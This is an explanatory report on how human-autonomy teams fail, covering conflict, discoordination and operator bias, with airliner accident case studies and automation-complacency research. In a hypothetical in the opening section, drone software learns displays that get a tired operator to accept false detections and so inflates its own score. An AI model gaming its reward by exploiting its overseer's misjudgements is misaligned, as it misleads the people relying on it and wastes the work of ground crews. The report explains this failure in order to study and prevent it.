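# Human-autonomy teaming and its failures through conflict, discoordination and operator bias

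## What human-autonomy teams are and three ways they fail

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more partly self-directed machines that depend on each other to reach a common goal. Examples include a fighter pilot flying alongside an uncrewed aircraft that picks its own route, and a rescue coordinator working with a search drone. The operator is the person who works with, directs or supervises the machine. The autonomous component is the part of the system that chooses some of its own actions, whether by fixed rules or by a policy learned from data. The two share an environment, so the actions of each change the situation the other faces. Researchers were writing about computers as team members in the 1990s, but the term "human-autonomy team" became common only in the second half of the 2010s, as machines that could fill that role reached the laboratory.

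### Teammate or tool

A human-autonomy team differs from a person using equipment because its members depend on each other and the machine directs part of its own behaviour. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese and his co-authors reviewed 76 studies in which two or more members worked interdependently toward a common goal. At least one member had to be an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency, meaning latitude to decide and act. All 76 studies used simulations, mostly of military or emergency work, so they provide less evidence about real operations than their number suggests.

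Interdependence is the easier condition to check. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* excludes a soldier's gun, helmet and map from the team, even if the soldier relies heavily on them, because they have no capabilities that interlock with the soldier's. For the same reason, people who each report to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team.

Self-direction is harder to explain, so Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines. A pilot treats an advanced autopilot as one more control, like the floor buttons in a lift, but would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot performs a narrow function that the pilot can easily verify, whereas the drone requires the pilot to give up control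 and trust that help will come when needed. On this account, autonomy can respond to situations its designer did not foresee, while ordinary automation does a well-defined job within limits its designer set.

Real machines don't always fall clearly on one side of that line, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction depends partly on who is judging, since both kinds of machine run on algorithms. The National Academies ask two more practical questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A person who acts only on an order has little autonomy for that action, while a spacecraft that enters safe mode when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy for that function, however simple the rule behind it. This matters for studying failures because a crude fixed rule can override a person just as firmly as a sophisticated learned policy.

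Some definitions are more demanding. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, reserve the term for systems in which collaboration, machine autonomy and human involvement are all high. Lyons and colleagues require five elements: agency, communication, a way to convey intent, shared mental models and interdependence. These are sensible requirements for a good team, but a definition that included them would exclude many of the teams that fail, since lacking a shared mental model is one of the ways to fail. The less demanding definition therefore suits this report better.

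The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team". He argues that it leads users to expect more than designers can deliver, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the person is in charge. The National Academies committee kept the metaphor, arguing that more capable machines create a greater need for coordination. It added that calling a person and a machine a team does not make them equals in authority or responsibility. Many operators seem to agree that they are not equals, since *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate. The dependence and the failures that come with it exist whatever the operator calls the machine.

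### Dividing the work

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than the term "human-autonomy teaming". *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report for the American board planning future air traffic control, compared the two in a list that engineers still cite. It rated people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience and reasoning from cases to new principles, and machines better at fast or forceful responses, repetitive work, calculation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. The ten psychologists behind the report warned that they could not foresee what machines might later do, and machines can now do a good part of what the list assigned to people.

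Their doubts about supervision have held up better. They judged that having a person watch automation do the work was one of the worst arrangements for keeping anyone alert. They also saw that a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. This understanding is now called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. An operator who looks up to find a drone hovering needs to see where it is, work out why it stopped and judge how long its battery will last before a command is likely to be useful.

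Projection draws on a mental model, an internal account of how something works that a person or machine uses to predict it. Situation awareness covers the present and the next few moments, while a mental model is lasting knowledge. An operator may know exactly where the drone is but not what it will do when its battery runs low. The drone's software may also contain a model of the operator, which may only predict the next command. When team members have compatible models of the task and of each other, researchers call these shared mental models.

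Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation that describes how much of a decision the machine makes. In the form that later researchers adopted, the operator does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. The operator is entitled to less information at each level after that, until at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the operator. McNeese and his co-authors set their threshold for a human-autonomy team at level 5.

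*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved and so improve their situation awareness. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that greater autonomy does not consistently help or harm. Results depend on how the person and the machine share control, how smoothly responsibility shifts between them, and whether the person keeps track of events. The scale of automation levels records who acts and who can object, but it leaves out what each side wants and expects of the other, which is where the failures arise.

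### One search, three failures

Drones already work in rescue teams. After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people searched alongside dogs and drones. The National Academies use the case to argue that a drone can be a valuable team member without searching the way a person would. Suppose a walker is missing on a moor, and an operator at the roadside directs a drone that plans its own path and marks shapes on the video that might be a person. The operator needs the drone to see the far slopes, and has to check the shapes it marks because its software cannot reliably tell a body from a boulder. Even when every component works as its designer intended, the team can fail in three ways.

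Conflict is a failure in which the machine's goals or actions oppose the operator's. Suppose the drone has nine minutes of charge left and is six minutes from home. Its battery rule holds three minutes in reserve, so it turns back. The operator then notices a patch of red one minute further out and steers toward it. Flying there, hovering for a minute and flying seven minutes home would use all nine minutes. The operator is willing to use the reserve for a possible sighting, but the rule gives priority to the aircraft. The drone corrects each push on the stick, and the struggle uses up charge until the drone can no longer reach the patch and get home.

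Neither side is plainly wrong. The red patch could be the walker's jacket, but a headwind could bring the drone down in a bog and end the search. Although the operator and designer both want the walker found, the operator's command conflicts with the designer's rule. Better sensors would not remove this conflict, so someone has to decide beforehand who may use the reserve.

Discoordination needs no such opposition. Both sides pursue the same goal, but the machine does not account for what the operator knows, intends or will do. The test is whether the machine's model of the person is wrong or absent, and whether a correct one would have prevented the failure. Suppose the walker is in sector A with probability 0.6 or in sector B with probability 0.4. The operator has a long-range camera on the truck, there is time for each of them to search one sector, and a search always finds anyone who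 is there. The chance of success depends on the pair of choices:

| | Drone searches A | Drone searches B |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator searches A** | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Operator searches B** | 1 | 0.4 |

Software that sends the drone wherever the walker is most likely to be will choose A. If the operator reasons the same way and also chooses A, the team succeeds with probability 0.6, whereas splitting up would have guaranteed success.

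Let *p* be the drone software's estimate of the probability that the operator will search A. Sending the drone to A succeeds with probability 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 − 0.4*p*. Sending it to B succeeds with probability *p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is 0.4 + 0.6*p*. B is better when *p* is above 0.6. The best place to send the drone therefore depends on a forecast of where the operator will search as well as on the evidence about the walker.

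A bad forecast can also be worse than none. If the software sets *p* at 0.9, it sends the drone to B with a predicted success rate of 0.94. But if the operator has also gone to B, assuming that any drone would take the more likely sector, the true chance of success is 0.4.

Two sound plans can be incompatible, and teammates may not have time to fix this with a short radio call. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this incompatibility in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with two language models that had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American driving rules, which call for pulling over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which call for the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Teams that include people face the same difficulty. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*,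 a review, links weaker coordination in human-autonomy teams to the synthetic members' lack of anticipation, especially when something unexpected happens.

In bias exploitation, the machine scores better by its own objective because the operator misjudges, whether or not anyone intended it. The test is whether the machine's score rises when the operator errs and the facts on the ground stay the same. Suppose the drone's software learns from experience and earns a point for every detection the operator accepts. It marks 100 shapes, of which four are real traces of the walker. With a plain display, the operator accepts the four real traces and six false ones, for a score of 10. The software varies its displays and keeps whatever raises the score. It settles on tight crops, a red outline and a high confidence figure, shown late in the shift. The tired operator now accepts the same four traces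 and 26 false ones. The score rises to 30, but the search has found no more real traces and ground crews have 20 more false detections to check.

This can happen even if the software has no concept of tiredness, as long as its score counts acceptance as success. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence, can cause the operator's mistakes. The operator might make the same mistakes with a fixed display and a machine that had no score to raise, but then nothing would be exploiting them. Awarding points only for detections that a ground crew confirms would remove the reward for false ones.

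Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three types: miscoordination, where agents have the same goal; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate although people want them to compete. The first two closely resemble discoordination and conflict in human-autonomy teams, but the scheme has no separate category for gains from a person's misjudgement.

One incident can meet more than one of these tests. If the drone turns home without showing its remaining charge, the commands conflict, and the design has also failed to account for what the operator knows. The operator may take the turn for a malfunction and fight it harder. One failure can also cause another. An operator who has lost several struggles for control of the stick may stop objecting and accept whatever appears on the screen, which is the behaviour that a score based on acceptances rewards.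 If the software treats those acceptances as considered judgements, it will model the operator wrongly and plan the next search around beliefs the operator does not hold.

Distinguishing these failures still matters because fixing one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. With a more accurate model of the operator, the drone would go to the right sector, but that model would not resolve a conflict over whether a possible sighting is worth using the battery reserve. If the drone earns points when the operator accepts its reports, the same model would help its software predict when the operator is most likely to accept a boulder as a sighting.

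## Conflicts between pilots and autopilots, from the 1980s

The first large body of evidence on conflict came from airliner cockpits. During the 1980s, manufacturers began fitting airliners with a flight management system, a set of linked computers that can follow a programmed route from soon after take-off to the runway. Pilots of these "glass cockpit" aircraft, named for their screens, spent less of the flight steering by hand and more of it instructing and monitoring the computers.

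### Modes and surprises

Autopilot computers carry out instructions in one of many modes, and the mode determines what an input does. A mode error happens when an operator acts in a way that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Behind such an error is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode is active or what it does. When the machine then does something the operator did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise.

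Pilots can be wrong about the current mode even if they remember every button they pressed, because the flight management system also changes modes by itself. It does this when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a set altitude, or nears a safety limit. For example, if a pilot selects a rate of climb too steep to hold a safe speed, the system abandons that rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed.

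In the late 1980s the psychologist Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said there were modes they did not understand. To learn what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Pilots who had problems to report were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

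Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 38 concerned the way the computer planned a descent. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not enter the change. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew began the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path.

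Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews train for the aircraft, and finally tested 20 pilots in a simulator on an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of the 20 had flown the 737-300 on the line, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but they did much worse in unusual situations. When asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle. At that speed it is still driving the thrust levers toward full power, and if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. When the beam that guides the descent failed, some took several minutes to notice, although its indicator had vanished from the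 display they were looking at.

Some of these results come from pilots' answers to questions rather than their actions under pressure, and the sample was a small group of volunteers from one airline. Even so, experience helped less than one might hope. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If other pilots are as unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, surveys like Wiener's underestimate the problem.

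Most of these surprises are cases of discoordination, since the pilot and the computer are both meant to fly the route that air traffic control has cleared. They become conflicts when the pilot tries to correct the aircraft while the computer keeps following its mode. The abandoned take-off is a small example, in which the pilot pulls the levers back while the autothrottle pushes them forward.

### Nagoya, 1994

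On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders. At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which a pilot uses to give up a landing and climb away. The engines gained power and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed, told him to disengage go-around mode and warned him twice more that it was still active, but neither pilot managed to cancel it.

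Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The cockpit recording does not show who did it or why. The commission thought the pilots may have wanted the autopilots' help in getting back to the descent path. But the autopilots were still in go-around mode, so they commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

The two sides were working different parts of the tail. The wheel moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabilizer, a process known as trimming. As the pilot pushed the nose down with the elevator, the autopilot trimmed it up with the stabilizer to hold its own path:

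| Local time | Elevator, nose down | Stabilizer, nose up |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:18 | 3.5° | 5.3° |
| 20:14:25 | 5.6° | 6.7° |
| 20:14:31 | 6.0° | 9.5° |
| 20:14:37 | 8.5° | 12.3° |

By the last of these readings, the stabilizer was close to its limit. The crew disengaged the autopilots about 12 seconds later, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it, and nothing in the cockpit drew attention to its position. As the aircraft slowed, a protective function called alpha floor detected the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. It applied full thrust. More thrust also raises the nose on this aircraft, and because the stabilizer was so far out of position, the nose rose violently.

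The captain took over at about 510 feet, apparently still intending to land, but then decided to climb away. The nose rose to 52 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled at about 1,700 feet. It hit the ground at 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The commission found no malfunction that contributed to the accident. It listed 12 causes, several of them errors by the crew, who did not understand the mode change or what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot. The captain may have believed that he could keep overriding it safely, perhaps because of his earlier experience on the Boeing 747. The commission also faulted an unclear manual and the lack of a direct warning. The original design had included a sound that signalled stabilizer movement, but Airbus dropped it, and the commission thought Airbus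 had not studied the consequences enough.

Three similar incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had earlier left an aircraft out of trim. Airbus had already issued a software change that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. But it had labelled the change "Recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the computers next needed repair. French regulators made it compulsory four months after the crash.

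### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The conflict in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents began with a false sensor reading, whereas every instrument had worked at Nagoya. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down when the wings seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

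Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), states that MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to crews, took its data from a single faulty sensor. The pilots repeatedly raised the nose and MCAS lowered it again until they lost control.

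The previous day's crew had a similar problem in the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor that drives the stabilizer. They did not report the defect fully, and engineers did not fix it. KNKT also examined Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise such a failure and respond. Those assumptions mattered because the design relied on the crew as the safeguard against a bad sensor. But Karmini and Mason (2019) reported in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly.

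On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. This crew did switch off the stabilizer motor, but at their speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed it to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS that the crew had not asked for. French and American investigators took the rare step of publishing critical comments, as AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an object, most likely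 a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and noted that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months earlier. Neither point makes the design look better, because bird strikes are ordinary events for airliners and a crew with that information still could not keep control of the aircraft.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

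### Who has the last word

These accidents bear on an older dispute over whether pilots or automation should have final authority. Charles Billings of NASA made the best-known case for pilots in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation Philosophy* (1991). He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight, and that to command they must be involved and informed, and have automation that behaves predictably. A designer can't foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out of the dive at about twice the force the airframe was designed to withstand. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed. A computer that enforced the design limit would have made the pull-out gentler, and the aircraft might not have recovered in time.

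Airbus took the opposite approach with the A320, which entered service in 1988. In normal operation, its computers keep the wings' angle to the airflow, the bank angle and the load on the airframe within fixed limits, however hard the pilot pulls. The argument for hard limits is that frightened pilots are bad at judging the limits of safe flight. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the computers allow, with no risk of a stall. Boeing gave its 777 softer limits, which resist the pilot but can be overridden with enough force.

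Air France Flight 447 supports the Airbus view. Ice blocked the speed probes of an A330 over the Atlantic in 2009, and the computers, left without reliable data, withdrew their protection against a stall. One of the pilots then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The protection would probably have saved them. A year earlier, on a Qantas A330, a faulty unit had fed false angles to the computers, which twice pitched the aircraft down and injured more than 100 people. Limits that pilots can't exceed depend on reliable data, as MCAS did, although it was not a hard limit.

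The pilots at Nagoya formally had final authority over the autopilot, since each control wheel had a button that disconnected it, but about half a minute went by before anyone disconnected it. They lacked an accurate idea of what the autopilot was doing, so Billings's demand that pilots be informed matters as much as his demand that they be in command. Nagoya is usually cited in support of pilots' authority, and the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission did recommend that pilots be able to take control safely by applying enough force to the wheel, at any altitude and in any phase of flight.

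The accidents support a narrower rule than either camp's. A frightened pilot's instinctive push or pull should be enough to override an automatic function that opposes it, and no function should be able to overpower the crew based on a single sensor's reading. The accidents do not show whether hard limits prevent more deaths than they cause. Flights on which a limit prevents a stall seldom produce accident reports, so the crash record is biased against limits.

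### Finding conflicts in advance

Engineers can use model checking to look for such conflicts before they occur in flight. A program explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), John Rushby added a second model that represents what the pilot believes the autopilot will do. The program runs both models together and searches for states in which they disagree. Rushby applied this method to an incident in which an MD-88 airliner climbed through the altitude its crew had set.

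A simple model of the Nagoya crash shows how this works. It includes only the mode (landing or go-around), the autopilot (on or off), the height (above or below 400 feet) and whether the pilot is pushing on the wheel. The rule is that the stabilizer must never move nose up while the pilot pushes the nose down. A search finds a three-step sequence that breaks this rule: the pilot triggers the go-around lever, engages the autopilot and pushes on the wheel. Airbus's software change prevents this above 400 feet in go-around mode, because the push then disconnects the autopilot. But the search still finds the same sequence below 400 feet and another violation in landing mode. An exhaustive search could have identified both gaps before the crash. Afterward, the NTSB asked for the autopilot to disconnect regardless of altitude or mode, which closes them.

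*Petri Net-Based Modelling of Human–Automation Conflicts in Aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) represents pilot and autopilot as two agents in one Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark what is currently true and move when the conditions for a change hold. If the autopilot changes mode without the pilot noticing, the pilot's tokens can get stuck because the condition for moving them will never hold, and this deadlock marks a conflict.

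They also tested their predictions on people, which is rarer. They designed an autopilot, found three conflicts in its net and included all three in a simulator flight for ten general aviation pilots. Eight never noticed the first conflict, which put them at risk of colliding with another aircraft. All ten noticed the other two, but three handled the second badly, and only one said he had understood what the autopilot was doing in the third. Ten pilots are too few to estimate how often such conflicts would cause harm, but the experiment shows that a diagram can predict problems that pilots then have.

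Both methods depend on what the analyst assumes about the pilot. Sarter and Woods found that pilots trained on the same aircraft held different mistaken beliefs about it, so a model built on one set of beliefs will miss conflicts that arise from others. Hazard analysis starts with the harm to be prevented, but it also needs some account of what operators believe.

### Measuring the disagreement

A search of this kind finds that a conflict is possible but doesn't measure how far apart the person and the automated system are at a given moment. Wen (2023) proposed ways to measure this in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, mainly for chemical plants and other process industries. Wen defines conflict as a difference in observation, interpretation or action between a person and an automated system. A difference in observation typically leads to a difference in interpretation and then in action,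 as with the MAX. Interpretations or actions can also differ when observations agree, for example when a machine guesses the operator's goal wrongly.

The observation difference is the machine's reading minus the operator's:

VOD = *x*ₐ − *x*ₕ

Wen treats each reading as the normal value plus whatever has corrupted it. Subtracting one from the other cancels the normal value and leaves

VOD = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage

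The size of the difference, *d*, is |*x*ₐ − *x*ₕ|. With several variables, *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

For interpretation, each side picks one category from a list. A vector *y* has a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others, and the interpretation difference is VID = *y*ₐ − *y*ₕ. If each side instead assigns probabilities *P* to the categories, Wen measures the distance by cross-entropy, −Σ *P*ₐ ln *P*ₕ. The action difference, VAD = *U*ₐ − *U*ₕ, compares each side's intended control settings, and its distance has the same square-root form as the observation distance.

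For example, a tank should be 60% full, but its sensor is stuck at 50%, while an operator looking through a sight glass sees 80%. The observation difference is 50 − 80 = −30 percentage points. The controller classifies the level as "too low", coded (1, 0), and the operator classifies it as "too high", coded (0, 1), so the interpretation difference is (1, −1). The controller sets the inlet valve 70% open and shuts the outlet, but the operator wants the inlet shut and the outlet 40% open. The action difference is (70, −40), with a distance of √(70² + 40²), or about 81.

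So far the measures describe the disagreement fairly well, but they do not show which side is right, because a misread sight glass could produce the same −30 as a stuck sensor. They also cannot detect a mistake that both sides share. If the operator had no sight glass and relied on a screen fed by the stuck sensor, both would read 50%, the difference would be zero and the tank would overflow.

The trouble grows when Wen turns distance into danger. The paper sets severity at *S* = *e*^*d* − 1 and risk at probability times severity. The value of *d* depends on the unit, and the exponential magnifies that dependence enormously. For the same disagreement in a tank five metres tall:

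| Unit | Controller | Operator | Distance *d* | Severity *e*^*d* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tank | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Metres | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Per cent | 50 | 80 | 30 | about 10 trillion |

The combined distance also depends on the units. If the controller and operator also disagree by 2°C about the temperature, the level difference dominates when the level is expressed in per cent, and the temperature difference dominates when the level is expressed as a fraction. Dividing each difference by a safe range would help, but choosing that range would then be the main difficulty. Even a well-scaled distance ignores the actual state of the tank. A 30-point difference in level matters far more when the true level is 80% and rising than when it is 40%.

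Wen assumes the exponential and does not derive it from accidents or from any model of harm. The probability formula cannot be used as printed, because it has the probability on both sides and leaves out the distance. Cross-entropy is also an odd choice, because it is not zero when the two sides agree. If the controller and operator both put 90% on "too low" and 10% on "too high", the cross-entropy is 0.33.

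The paper reports no trial with operators or a plant, and Wen concedes that human decision-making is still a black box and that how to quantify it is debatable. The sorting into observation, interpretation and action is still useful, because each calls for a different repair. For example, a second sensor would have helped on the MAX but not at Nagoya. Wen also suggests promptly referring a conflict to a third person outside the team. There might be time for that with a slowly filling tank, but the crew at Nagoya had only 100 seconds.

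### When neither side is faulty

Wen's formula for the observation difference assumes that a sensor, a network or a person has gone wrong. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026, *Theoretical and Applied Ergonomics*) examines "reasonable disagreements", in which person and machine can each justify a different conclusion. It argues that analyses based on control inputs may miss such conflicts, since the dispute is over a judgement rather than a valve or a control column.

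In the search for the missing walker, for example, the last phone signal points to sector A, while the walker's habits point to sector B. The drone's software gives the signal a weight of 0.7 and the habits 0.3, so it favours A by 0.4. The operator reverses the weights and favours B by the same margin. Both received the same evidence and neither misread it, so Wen's observation difference is zero.

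According to Matthews and colleagues, how such a dispute should be resolved depends on how the operator sees the machine. An operator who sees it as an advanced tool will treat the disagreement as technical, and records of past searches could show which weights predict better. If the operator sees it more like a colleague, its persistence may seem like a lack of support or a claim to a role that belongs to a person. More data may not settle this conflict, and the researchers suggest that the machine would need to explain itself and negotiate in conversation.

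Operators of conventional automation have often resolved disagreements with the machine by ignoring it and trusting their own judgement. This protects them from a bad sensor, but they also discard the machine's correct advice and learn nothing about when to rely on it. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary because humanlike conflicts of this kind are too new to have produced much evidence.

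## Operators who rely too much on automation, from 1983

Unlike pilots who fight an autopilot, some operators fail because they don't notice that anything is wrong. They have stopped checking the machine or have accepted a wrong answer from it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is likely in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about chemical plants and similar industries. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they can't automate. Those tasks are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

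### Out of the loop

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may have become a novice again. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. The first people to monitor automated plants could draw on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, but Bainbridge worried that their successors would never have learned those skills.

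Operators also need situation awareness, which takes time to build. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator monitoring automation who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard, as the Fitts report had warned. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Alarms help, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log achieves little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985, the autopilot on the China Airlines 747 held the aircraft steady against the pull of a failed engine. When the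 captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell.

People who have been watching a process rather than controlling it are slow to notice a failure and slow or clumsy when they take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge offered arguments and examples but few measurements. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled results from 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, people's workload fell and their routine performance improved, but their situation awareness declined and they coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These drawbacks were greater when the machine chose actions as well as organising information.

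Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the point to reliability in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Her "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and to take over successfully when it fails. Better automation can still make a team safer, but by less than one would expect. Suppose an aid fails in 10 of every 1,000 cases and its operators miss 20% of the failures, so that two do harm. A better aid cuts failures by four-fifths, to two in 1,000, but its operators have grown so used to it that they miss 80% of them. On average 1.6 failures then do harm, only one-fifth fewer than before.

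In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how well 204 students in simulated air traffic control took over when automation failed. Half worked with automation that detected conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close, and moved one of the aircraft. The other half had automation that only highlighted pairs converging at the same altitude, and decided for themselves whether to act. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve a missed conflict, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. Students with the simpler version, who stayed more involved, raised more false alarms.

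The researchers also asked students every three minutes about their workload, fatigue and trust, to try to predict who would respond badly to a failure. In the group's earlier study, students whose trust in the automation had risen were slower to step in. This time, students whose trust had risen caught more of the conflicts the automation missed, while those who reported more workload or fatigue than usual caught fewer. These opposite results for trust give designers little basis for using trust ratings to decide when an operator needs help.

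The laboratory figures come from students with a few hours' practice, and may overstate the harm from automation in some workplaces, because professionals such as air traffic controllers have procedures, colleagues and years of experience to fall back on. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professional nuclear plant operators and did not find it.

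### Complacency and automation bias

An operator who knows how to take over may still not notice when to do so because they aren't checking the system. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, so someone who rarely checks a very reliable system is not necessarily complacent. Suppose the search operator needs ten seconds to look again at a patch of moor that the drone's software has marked as empty, and missing the walker there would add two hours to the search. A second look is worthwhile if the label has more than a 10/7,200 chance of being wrong, or about 0.14%.

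A rule of thumb in statistics is that after *n* successes without a failure, the error rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/*n*. After 500 correct labels in a row, that is 0.6%, more than four times the threshold. The operator would need to see about 2,160 correct labels in a row before the record alone justified no longer checking. Few people would wait that long to feel confident, and the operator might feel entitled to stop after 500.

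*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with 82% for those with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently however reliable the routine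 was.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an operator who divides attention sensibly among several jobs will sometimes be looking elsewhere when an aid fails. To show complacency, researchers have to compare how much people check with how much they should. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) made this comparison in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, with 24 participants running a simulated process plant. An aid diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded which readings each participant looked up before acting on its diagnosis. Participants looked up too few readings to verify the diagnosis, and those who checked least were most likely to follow a false one.

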